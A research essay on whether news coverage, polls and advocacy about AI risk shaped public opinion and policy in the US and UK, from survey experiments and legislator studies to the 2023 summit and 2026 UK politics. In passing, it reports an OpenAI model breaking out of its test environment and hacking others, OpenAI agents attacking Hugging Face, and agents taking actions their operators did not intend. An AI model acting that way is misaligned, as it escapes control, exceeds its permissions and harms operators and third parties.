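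The experiments also seem to conflict with the Dutch panel study, which found no detectable effect of news on opinions of ChatGPT. Both results could be right, because experimenters question people soon after they read a headline, whereas newspaper readers may have forgotten the article by the time a pollster questions them.

### Which dangers people would act on

Trippenbach and colleagues had Americans judge 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time.

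Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and were worst or second worst in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of six. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

This method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show how persuasive any of them is. Even if all 18 had strongly persuaded people, one theme would still have come last. Each theme also had only three messages, and the mental health theme scored badly largely because of one of them, in which someone says AI had been a good therapist until it made them "doubt what's even real anymore". Without that message, the theme's average rose to zero, meaning people picked the other two as best about as often as worst.

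Choosing a message in a survey is also much easier than acting on it. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. The highest-scoring theme may therefore produce less political pressure than its score suggests.

Trippenbach and colleagues also found that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low too. Before then, the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, the open letter calling for a pause and the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park had all received heavy news coverage. Low search numbers are poor evidence about opinion, since people can support a law without looking it up, but they are better evidence that the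 statement didn't lead many people to find out more about regulation.

The large British study that Ng criticised without naming was very probably by the research group Social Change Lab. Ng said he had learned of it from the AI Panic blog. Reletter's *AI Panic* page, part of a newsletter directory, shows that the blog covered a study called *Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?* Social Change Lab had already sought funding for experiments on that question. In its proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the group complained that most people told pollsters they were concerned about AI but few joined campaigns or put pressure on politicians.

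*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes Social Change Lab's March 2026 trial. The group randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on the resulting index, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

The index's top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the scores are relative, so the 14 probably doesn't mean that 14% of people would act to prevent extinction. The trial did measure some real behaviour, as more than a quarter of participants had signed a petition for AI regulation by the end. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. The researchers also noticed an effect from the news, with many more participants writing angrily about children's safety in the week when a scandal over fake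 nude images made with the chatbot Grok peaked.

Messages about extinction came last in both the American and the British test. The two tests are harder to compare on other themes because Trippenbach and colleagues included no message about the environment in the American one. An environmental message might have beaten the jobs message in the United States, as it did in Britain, or environmental messages might work better in Britain.

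The essay reports the same pattern outside surveys. PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. A petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. But signing a petition takes less effort than travelling to a protest, and people living near a proposed data centre have a personal reason to oppose it. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which argument is more persuasive.

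If people behave in politics as they did in these tests, stories about extinction should put less pressure on legislators than stories about jobs or the environment.

Campaigners may be able to combine several dangers in one argument. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI risk. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how much they like what they are hearing. The firm recommends starting the argument for safety rules with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. The argument then moves to the OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and hacked others, and only after that to future catastrophe.

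Engagious found that this argument worked with both sexes and both political groups. People may respond better to a warning of catastrophe if it first describes something that has already happened. But focus groups are small, and participants can influence one another. A survey experiment could test the idea by giving randomly assigned groups the argument's three parts in different orders.

### How much people change their minds, and for how long

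A longer argument might persuade people more than a headline does. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's views before and after the event.

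The researchers asked people how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies went largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven probability bands. Among the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match, the median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band.

The median, or the middle person's answer, overstates the change because the bands are so wide that it can only stay where it was or jump by 20 points. The average rose by much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

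Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. However, Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, so people who found the talk surprising might have decided they had known little beforehand. That would make newcomers seem more persuadable than they are.

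The audience was very different from the general public. They had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute in July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement. About 40 of the roughly 180 attendees filled in only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed than those who filled in both.

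There was also no control group. Chance is a poor explanation for the 29-to-6 split, because random changes would have gone up about as often as down. But Soares is both the speaker and a co-author, and people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may give the answer he would like, even anonymously. A control group could have heard a talk on another subject, or one by a critic of Soares, before answering the same questions.

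A pilot study by Wilson has a similar weakness. After three minutes reading an article about superintelligence, 52% of people were at least moderately more worried that AI could cause a catastrophe, and 56% were at least moderately keener on federal regulation. These figures are percentages of people whose views shifted, so they can't be compared with the six-point average rise at Harvard. The study also had no group that read something else, so it can't show how much of the change came from the article.

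Elite cues can also make people more favourable to AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which telling people about a scientific consensus increased their support for socially beneficial uses of AI. In public debate, people often hear opposing cues within the same week, so an experiment that shows them only one will tend to overstate that cue's effect.

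There is very little evidence about how long these effects last. Kestin and Soares repeated their questions at the event, and Trippenbach and colleagues interviewed each person once. If an increase in concern disappears within a week, it could affect a poll taken the next day but would hardly matter in an election six months later.

To measure this, researchers would have to contact the same people again after several weeks, along with a control group. The control group is essential because people's answers change anyway, as they did between Annenberg's two surveys. Kestin and Soares would find such a follow-up difficult because their survey was anonymous.

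## Research on how politicians learn of and use public opinion

A poll can influence a law only if politicians learn of the result and take it into account. Political scientists have studied whether they do by sending poll results to legislators, by asking legislators to guess what their voters think, and by comparing public opinion with the policies governments adopt. The best-known studies cover subjects such as taxes, guns and same-sex marriage, and none concerns AI.

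### Sending poll results to legislators

In the summer of 2008, New Mexico's legislature met in a special session to consider the governor's spending proposals, which included a one-time tax rebate. The political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 residents about the proposals and gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. These legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. Because they were chosen at random, receiving the results is the best explanation for the difference.

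The experiment is good evidence that a poll can change a vote, but it covered one state and a subject that had attracted little attention. A later analysis suggested that the poll results had also influenced legislators who did not receive them, but Coppock (2016), in *Information Spillovers*, withdrew that claim because of an error in his code.

Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, found little interest in polls. They invited 2,346 legislators to visit a website that showed what their constituents thought. Despite repeated invitations, only 11% opened it in the first experiment and 2.3% in the second. Those who opened it were no better afterwards at judging their constituents' opinions.

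The website in the first experiment covered eight issues, including abortion, gun sales and the minimum wage. It showed some legislators figures for their own district and others figures only for their region of the country. In a follow-up survey, legislators misjudged local opinion by an average of 17.5 percentage points on issues where they had seen district figures, and by 17.9 points where they had seen none. Only about 57 legislators both opened the website and answered the survey, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

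The two findings may be compatible. Butler and Nickerson gave New Mexico legislators one poll result, about a vote they were soon to cast. Kalla and Porter's legislators had to log in to a website to see results on familiar disputes, and most had probably taken a position on them years before. A bill on AI chatbots is closer to the New Mexico case, because many legislators are new to the subject and have no record to defend. If so, a poll on AI would have the most influence early on and less once the parties had taken sides.

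### How far politicians misjudge their voters

Politicians who don't look at polls still form an impression of what voters want. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2018) measured the accuracy of these impressions using 3,765 surveys of state legislators and candidates from 2012 and 2014. They asked politicians what percentage of people in their district would agree with a policy, and compared the 2014 answers with a survey of 56,200 Americans.

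Politicians from both parties overestimated how conservative their districts were. In the average district, 56.6% of people supported same-sex marriage, but politicians' average guess was 49.6%. They underestimated support for background checks on gun buyers by about 36 points. Although their guesses were too conservative nearly everywhere, the guesses still rose and fell with actual opinion from one district to the next, so politicians had some sense of local differences.

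Republican politicians made larger errors than Democrats. In districts that were evenly divided on same-sex marriage, the average Republican politician thought constituents opposed it by almost three to one. Wishful thinking can't fully explain the errors, because Democrats also overestimated how conservative their constituents were on nearly every issue.

Broockman and Skovron suggest that politicians were hearing from an unrepresentative group of people. In a 2008 survey, Republicans were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of the House of Representatives. They also cite field experiments in which a few dozen calls from constituents changed how legislators voted.

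Other influential people seem to misjudge the public differently. *Elites misperceive the public*, a Niskanen Center interview, covers later research by Alex Furnas and a colleague. The interviewer notes that their results confirm an earlier finding that people's own opinions bias their view of the public. The results gave less support to a general conservative bias.

Politicians could misjudge public opinion on AI in either direction, so the fact that they underestimated support for background checks on gun buyers doesn't show that they underestimate support for AI regulation. A state senator who receives 50 angry emails about a data centre, and none from people who are content with it, may overestimate public opposition. One who mostly meets software executives could underestimate it. An accurate poll could correct either senator's impression, if the senator read it and believed it.

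### Whose preferences predict policy

Politicians may also know what the majority wants but follow someone else. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) compares four theories of who influences American policy: average citizens, through elections; the wealthy; organised interest groups that represent the public broadly; or organised interest groups that lean towards business.

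Gilens and Page found that the wealthy and business groups had more influence over policy than average citizens. Replying to critics on the Election Law Blog, they wrote that less well-off Americans have "essentially no influence over what their government does". This refers to independent influence, the effect of one group's wishes after allowing for what the others want, so average citizens may still often get the policies they prefer.

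Critics replied that the wealthy and the middle class usually want the same things. Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016) notes that Gilens and Page had said this themselves, though most news coverage of their study left it out. According to a summary by the Institute for Free Speech, an advocacy group, *When do the Rich Win?* by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that the two groups agreed on roughly 90% of policies, and that the wealthy won 53% of the time when they disagreed.

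For 1,000 proposed policies, those figures mean that the two groups agree on about 900. Of the other 100, the wealthy get their way on 53 and the middle class on 47. Because the groups disagree so rarely, it is also hard to estimate each one's separate influence, since most policy outcomes are consistent with either group being in charge. Bashir (2015) also challenged Gilens and Page's statistical analysis.

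The critics' figures weaken the idea that the wealthy nearly always defeat the middle class, but they don't show who has influence. The middle class might have won many of its 47 cases because a powerful industry happened to be on its side, and counting wins can't distinguish that from the middle class's own influence.

For AI, the cases to look for are therefore those where voters and well-funded companies disagree. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 against blocking state AI laws, which may be one such case.

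### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed elected officials in American counties, cities and townships before and after ChatGPT's release. They put the same questions to separate samples of 524 officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023.

| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
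| Government should regulate AI, all officials | 56% | 74% |
| Government should regulate AI, Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Government should regulate AI, Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

Republicans made up a slightly larger share of the second sample (59%, up from 55%). That would have reduced overall support for regulation, so it can't explain the increase. Support rose by 25 points among Republicans and 9 among Democrats, but the difference between the increases was not statistically significant.

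Officials did not become significantly more likely to expect any particular harm. Across the two years, 83% thought AI would increase surveillance, 69% thought it would increase misinformation and 48% expected fewer jobs in their community. Support for specific policies, such as a tax on companies that use robots, did not change significantly either. Each official answered only a random selection of these questions, so the surveys could have missed small changes.

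Officials became keener on regulation without becoming more worried about surveillance or jobs, perhaps because they already expected these harms but had not thought of AI as something governments needed to deal with soon. That would resemble agenda-setting, but Hatz and colleagues did not measure how important officials thought AI was. The officials' gloomier answers about the period up to 2100 suggest that their general outlook changed, but the researchers also used that question in an experiment within the survey, which may have affected the answers.

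The surveys can't show whether news coverage caused the increase. By spring 2023, a town councillor could have read a warning about extinction, used ChatGPT, and heard a politician from her party call for new rules. Hatz and colleagues did not record which of these things each official had done, and they say they cannot rule out other influences. They also surveyed different people each year, so they couldn't see which individuals had changed their minds.

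The surveys also cannot show that officials were following the public, although Pew found that public concern about AI rose between 2022 and 2023 too. Officials and voters had access to the same chatbots and news, and could have reached similar conclusions independently. A better test would repeat the New Mexico experiment by giving randomly chosen officials a poll of their own residents' views on AI and comparing these officials' votes with those of officials who didn't receive the poll.

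Agreeing with a survey statement also commits an official to very little. In these surveys, 57% of officials thought their local government was unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and more than half felt too poorly informed to make such decisions. Local officials can still influence state law. Hatz and colleagues mention AI guidelines in Seattle that later shaped legislation in Washington state. But they caution that their results may not apply to state or federal politicians.

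### How AI became a party issue in the states

State legislators were interested in regulating AI before ChatGPT existed. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) emailed 7,355 of them in December 2021 and received answers from 129 legislative offices in 44 states. Of these, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Asked to choose between two statements, 73% said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, rather than something fairly easy to address.

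These answers came about a year before the surge in coverage that critics blame for AI regulation, which suggests that some legislators didn't need the coverage to want new rules. But only about 2% of those invited took part, and legislators who already cared about AI were probably the most likely to reply.

The parties disagreed more about what kind of regulation to adopt. Among Democrats, 67% supported formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred less formal oversight, and 8% wanted the industry to regulate itself. If a poll covers only whether voters want AI "regulated", a legislator therefore learns little from it about the part of a bill that the parties are likely to dispute.

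Jacobson and colleagues also asked legislators to rank seven groups, including the public, private companies, academics and the media, by how important it was to listen to them on AI policy. Republicans ranked companies much higher than Democrats did and put somewhat more weight on the public. Democrats gave more weight to academics, the federal government and international bodies. On ethical and social questions, academics came second on average in both parties. These rankings show whom legislators say they should listen to, which may differ from whom they hear from.

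Jacobson and colleagues studied how legislators acted on four state AI laws passed between 2019 and 2022. The first, in Idaho, concerned software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Its Republican sponsor originally wanted proof that such software was free of bias. After other legislators and a defence lawyers' representative objected, supporters argued mainly for transparency instead. The final bill required only that the public have access to information about how the software worked, and it passed unanimously.

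A trade association for bail insurers played a central part in drafting and amending the Idaho bill. Bail insurers earn money when defendants need bail to leave jail, so the industry wanted to regulate AI software that threatened its business by letting more people out without bail. A researcher who counted the law as a response to public alarm would have missed one of the main reasons for it.

A 2019 Illinois bill required employers to tell job applicants if AI would analyse their video interviews, and to get their consent. It passed with support from both parties. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment that required some employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and new staff. Some legislators objected to the burden on small businesses, even though the amendment included no penalties.

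Colorado passed a law in 2021 on the use of AI in insurance pricing. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed it or asked for major changes, while 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. The vote followed party lines. The next year, the legislature passed a bill restricting the use of facial recognition by police and schools, and some Republicans voted for it. Six academics supported the bill, and only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from the facial recognition company Clearview AI.

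Jacobson and colleagues conclude that AI divides the parties when a bill connects it to something they already fight about, such as racial discrimination or the size of government. They call it "subsystem shopping" when campaigners and politicians look for a policy field where a bill will meet less resistance. In Colorado, for example, covering both police and schools in one bill helped keep it from becoming a purely criminal justice dispute.

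They attribute the votes to the wording of the bills, the witnesses and existing party loyalties. They did not test whether polls mattered, so they can't rule out that some legislators had voters in mind. They also left out bills that failed. All four laws predate ChatGPT, and the researchers say that since then AI companies have coordinated their lobbying better and cooperation between the parties has become harder. The rise in Republican support that Hatz and colleagues found suggests that the parties may still agree on the general principle.

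After the coverage increased, legislators' interest did not necessarily lead to law. Hatz and colleagues report that states considered 191 AI bills in 2023 and enacted 14, about 7%.

### Polls prepared for lawmakers

Advocacy groups collect favourable polls so that legislators don't have to look for them. Public Citizen's memo *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (April 2026) warns that any lawmaker aligned with the AI industry is "on the wrong side of public opinion". It then lists 24 sets of poll results, each with a headline and a few percentages.

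Some of the polls in the memo come from organisations such as Pew and Quinnipiac. Others were commissioned, including five from the AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger regulation. The memo names the pollster or sponsor in each case but usually leaves out the full question, the sample size and the margin of error. A legislator's assistant short of time would find it hard to tell which results were the most reliable. One poll, by Echelon Insights for the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, appears twice under different headings.

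Public Citizen also claims more than the polls show when it says in its summary that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment". Many of the results are about slower or more regulated development. Voters could favour the careful approach that most chose in the Fox News poll, for example, and still want AI to succeed. Public Citizen also refers to polls from the past decade, although the oldest it lists is from December 2021.

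The claim that voters in both parties overwhelmingly reject federal preemption is also too strong. In a November 2025 YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, 57% of Americans opposed using a defence bill to block state AI laws, and 19% supported it. Among Trump voters, opponents outnumbered supporters by 43% to 25% but weren't a majority, and about a third took neither side.

The most direct appeal to legislators' self-interest is a January 2024 AI Policy Institute poll, which found that 76% of voters would prefer a candidate who supported regulating AI because its risks were so large. A question like this makes respondents think about AI alone and gives them a reason to favour regulation. It can't show how many would still choose that candidate despite disagreeing with them on taxes or healthcare.

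Legislators may not read a published memo, and a legislator who quotes a poll may have learned nothing from it. Suppose one senator is undecided about a chatbot bill in March, sees a poll of her state in April and becomes a sponsor in May. Another senator introduces the bill in January and quotes the same poll in April, much as Scott Wiener used polls to defend his California bill, SB 1047. Both might give the same speech, but the poll could have changed only the first senator's position. Even she might have changed her mind for another reason, such as a meeting with parents.

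The second senator's use of the poll could still affect the outcome. If he shows it to a colleague who fears losing her seat, she may decide that the bill is safe to support. To find this effect, researchers would need to know how she intended to vote before she saw the poll, which debate transcripts rarely include.

Politicians can also influence the opinion that a poll later measures. For *How Do Citizens React When Politicians Support Policies They Oppose?*, Broockman and Butler worked with state legislators who sent constituents letters about positions the constituents opposed. The letters moved the constituents' opinions towards the legislators' own.

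## The 2023 open letters, hearings and UK summit

Between March and November 2023, prominent people signed two public warnings about AI, polls found public alarm, and the American and British governments acted. Critics treat these months as their main example of the loop between news coverage, polls and political responses. The dates help test that claim, because a poll cannot have caused an earlier decision.

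| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a pause |
| April | YouGov asks Americans about a pause and about extinction; President Biden discusses AI with his science advisers |
| 16 May | Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testifies to a Senate subcommittee |
| 17 May | Reuters and Ipsos release a poll on whether AI threatens humanity |
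| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction |
| 7 June | Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announces an AI safety summit |
| 18–21 July | YouGov interviews voters for the AI Policy Institute |
| 21 July | The White House announces voluntary pledges by AI companies and says it is developing an executive order |
| August | The AI Policy Institute publishes its poll |
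| 30 October | Biden signs the executive order |
| 1–2 November | Governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park in England |

### Two warnings and a hearing

The signatories of the March letter, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, wanted AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. A pause was the one specific policy that campaigners, newspapers and pollsters all put to politicians that spring, and YouGov found majority support for it within weeks. Even so, no leading laboratory paused and no government made one do so.

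The May statement was a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contained no policy, so the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign a warning about their own technology without accepting any particular restriction on it.

Altman had gone further at the Senate hearing two weeks earlier, where he suggested that a new agency should license the most powerful models. He also acknowledged that badly designed rules could leave only big companies able to comply, as Meyer noted the next day. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, began by playing a recording of a software clone of his voice reading words written by ChatGPT. He said that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and should not repeat the mistake. Neither the demonstration nor the failure on social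 media, his two reasons for the hearing, involved a poll.

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten humanity and 22% disagreed. The poll came out the day after the hearing, so it can't have prompted the hearing. The poll Monmouth published in February and the questions YouGov asked in April could have. Even if they did, the licensing agency Altman proposed still does not exist.

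Most people also wanted regulation before either warning appeared, so the coverage of 2023 did not create that majority, though Pew's figures suggest it may have made people more worried. A KPMG study published in February 2023 found that 71% of people across 17 countries thought AI regulation was necessary. *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, reports that 62% of more than 4,000 British adults surveyed in November 2022 said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI.

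### A think tank built around polls

Daniel Colson founded the AI Policy Institute in 2023. In its launch release, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (2023) said its purpose was to advocate oversight of AI to reduce potential catastrophic risks. In another release that August, it said it wanted lawmakers in Washington to work from "a common, nonpartisan set of resources".

For its first poll, YouGov interviewed 1,001 voters online, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. Axios' *Exclusive poll* reported that 72% wanted to slow down the development of AI and 8% wanted to speed it up. Of those polled, 56% supported a federal agency to regulate AI and 14% opposed it, while 82% didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI themselves. The poll also found that 86% believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe.

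The 72% figure depends partly on which answers respondents could choose from. In a poll by the firm Public First, one of several that AI Impacts compared, 33% wanted to slow AI development, 11% wanted to accelerate it, and 39% wanted it to continue at about the same pace. Both polls found more people in favor of slowing down than speeding up, but only the first would let a newspaper report that a majority wanted to slow down. The size of the gap varied more than which side was ahead, as it did when the pause question was worded differently.

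Axios reported the results exclusively, presenting them as a rare case of agreement between the parties. The poll therefore led to the news story, the reverse of the critics' loop, in which stories come first and polls measure their effect. In September, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute released its second poll and quoted Colson as saying policymakers should "pay close attention to the decisive signals voters are sending".

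### What moved the White House

The first poll appeared too late to have caused Biden's executive order. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) shows Biden speaking about AI at the White House on 21 July, while YouGov was still interviewing. He was announcing safety pledges from seven AI companies, and his staff said the same day that they were already developing an order. The institute's results, published in August, could still have affected the details of the draft, but no official has said that they did.

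Biden's interest in AI began earlier. His administration published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release. According to *Biden shocks Big Tech with an executive order* (Jones, 2023), he met his science and technology advisers in April 2023 to discuss AI. The Independent reports that he held meetings about the technology in the months before he signed the order.

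Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president's concern had been building for months, and that Biden was particularly bothered by voice cloning and AI-generated images of himself (IT Brew, 2023). Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David in which the villain is a rogue AI. According to Fortune (2023), the film helped inspire the order, but Reed said only that if Biden hadn't already been concerned, it would have given him plenty more to worry about.

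The film complicates both sides' arguments. It supports the critics' view that frightening stories, even fictional ones, reach politicians. But it reached the president directly, without first alarming voters or showing up in a poll. It also opened in July, three months after the meeting with the science advisers.

Reed's silence about polls is weak evidence that they didn't matter. He was describing another man's motives after the event, and a White House would rather say that a president was responding to a danger than to a poll. The dates are stronger evidence, at least for the institute's poll.

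Companies and funded advisers had other ways to reach officials. Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House on 4 May. In October, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was helping to pay for policy fellows whom a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, had placed in congressional offices and federal agencies. A fellow who worries about catastrophe can influence a draft policy without voters knowing. But the funding doesn't show what any fellow wrote or whether anyone senior accepted it.

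The order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and it told agencies to work on privacy, jobs and consumer protection. Most respondents to the institute's poll had wanted AI development slowed, but nothing in the order did that. Someone who thought the order went too far would have to blame something more specific than general alarm, because general alarm pointed towards a different policy.

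Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Pew's measure of public concern about AI hardly moved between 2023 and 2025, so the revocation did not follow a drop in concern. The two presidents' decisions also did not match their own supporters' fears. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, 70% of Trump voters saw AI as a threat to humanity, compared with 60% of Biden voters, yet Biden signed the order and Trump revoked it. Voters can fear AI and still dislike that particular order, but if each president had been responding to alarm among his own voters, one would expect Trump to have been slower to remove the rules.

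### How Britain came to host a summit

Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May 2023, and their joint statement afterwards mentioned existential threats. A week later, after news coverage of the extinction statement, he said people would be concerned by the reports and that he wanted to reassure them the government was looking at the matter carefully. He announced the summit on 7 June.

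Sunak's remarks are the clearest sign in this sequence that news coverage affected a head of government. He had already heard about the risk from the companies, but he expected the news to worry people and spoke to reassure them. He did not need a poll to expect this. The Ada Lovelace and Turing survey came out only in June, and its interviews took place before ChatGPT's release.

By September, the government was presenting the summit as part of its claim to lead the world in safe AI. UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) records a ministerial statement that AI would bring enormous opportunities as well as significant new risks. Shortly before the summit, Sunak said in a speech that people did not need to lose sleep over AI's extreme risks and that Britain would not rush to regulate. Both remarks make it unlikely that he was using public alarm to win support for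 a law.

At Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that recognised the possibility of catastrophic harm from AI. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, and leading companies agreed to let governments test new models before release. Critics can fairly say that talk of extinction put AI risk on the agenda of heads of government, but these measures were all voluntary, and the summit created no new legal duty for any AI company.

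### A British majority without a law

Before winning the general election of July 2024, Britain's Labour Party promised in its manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models (Parker, *Great (public) expectations*, 2025). Public opinion gave the new government no reason to go back on this promise. In a follow-up survey of 3,513 people, 72% said laws and regulation would increase their comfort with AI, ten percentage points more than in 2022 (Ada Lovelace Institute, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, 2025).

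A later poll for the institute found 89% support for an independent AI regulator with powers of enforcement, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* reports that a smaller majority, 58%, supported an independent regulator in the 2024 survey, which used a probability sample. The 89% figure is probably at the high end. The institute argues for stronger rules, and a question about a regulator "with powers" may invite people to agree.

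The 89% result appeared in December 2025, one day after the technology minister had effectively ruled out a general AI bill for the foreseeable future (Hersey, 2025). It did not change the government's position. In a written answer the next month, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister responsible for AI, said that regulators should deal with most AI systems "at the point of use", and he would not speculate about legislation. Under this approach, a hospital's diagnostic software, for example, would come under health rules instead of a general AI law. Only the previous autumn, the Ada Lovelace Institute had thought that draft legislation could come by April or May 2026, according to MLex's *UK businesses could see an AI bill by April 2026*.

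Two institutes drew different conclusions about legislation from public unease about AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute took it as a reason for a new law. The Tony Blair Institute, an influential think tank, found with Ipsos that 38% of people in Britain lacked trust in AI-generated content and 39% saw AI as a risk to the economy. It recommended giving existing regulators more resources and avoiding a general AI bill, as Hersey (2025) reports in *UK think tank calls for better-resourced regulators not new legislation for AI*.

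### ControlAI in Parliament

ControlAI, the nonprofit that also pays online creators to cover AI risk, took its polls directly to members of Parliament. It commissioned one from YouGov in January 2025. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) lists 87% support for a safety regime for AI development, 74% for making the government's AI institute a regulator, and 60% for prohibiting AI that is smarter than humans. Support is widest for the mildest proposal, but ControlAI campaigns mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.

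The poll results went first to TIME, where Perrigo (2025), in *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI*, contrasted the public's wishes with the government's much looser rules. According to BGR, a statement signed by 16 lawmakers from both major parties accompanied the poll. The lawmakers had therefore agreed to sign before the poll was public, so news coverage of it can't have recruited them, though ControlAI may have shown them the results in private.

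By the end of 2025, more than 100 British lawmakers had backed ControlAI's call for regulation. The government department responsible told The Epoch Times that AI was "already regulated in the UK". Lawmakers also had sources of alarm other than voters. In one Commons question, recorded by Westminster Brief, a member asked about warnings from leading scientists, industry figures and Nobel laureates, a list that resembles the signatories of the 2023 statement. The member was responding to a cue from elites, and the public played no visible part.

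ControlAI then drafted a bill against the development of superintelligence. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026 as a private member's bill, a type of bill that a member proposes without the government. Such bills very rarely become law, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers refused to support the bill because it wasn't the "right approach", but left open narrower measures on national security.

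The campaign won support from individual politicians but did not lead to legislation. A backbencher risks little by signing a statement, but a government that legislates has to find parliamentary time and may upset companies whose investment it wants. BGR notes that Keir Starmer, the prime minister at the time, had come to favour using AI for economic growth.

### What changed in 2026

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026, and AI safety did not at first seem to be one of his main concerns. His AI minister, Narayan, began with chip manufacturing and AI-powered drones, according to the law firm TLT (2026). When a member of the House of Lords asked about AI legislation on 16 July, the minister pointed to a planned bill on regulation for growth.

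OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that same month. Berger, a British politician involved with ControlAI's campaign, complained to Fortune (2026) about having to scroll a long way down the news to find any report of the attack. Here a politician was more alarmed than the news editors, the reverse of the pattern the critics describe.

The government responded on 7 September. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) gave Parliament two main reasons for concern. First, Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, had found in tests that the length of the cyber tasks AI models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Second, over the summer, agents from several developers had taken serious actions that their operators did not intend. The institute had reported one of these incidents. The update listed no bill on frontier AI (the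 most capable models).

For some weeks ministers seemed unsure what to do. In a letter of 23 September to the chair of a Commons committee, Narayan (2026) denied having written to cabinet colleagues about AI regulation and said he was considering "the full range of potential interventions". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described the government as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. Narayan set out the government's plans on 12 October in a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes his promise to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that he had announced no new power, no timetable and no duty on AI developers.

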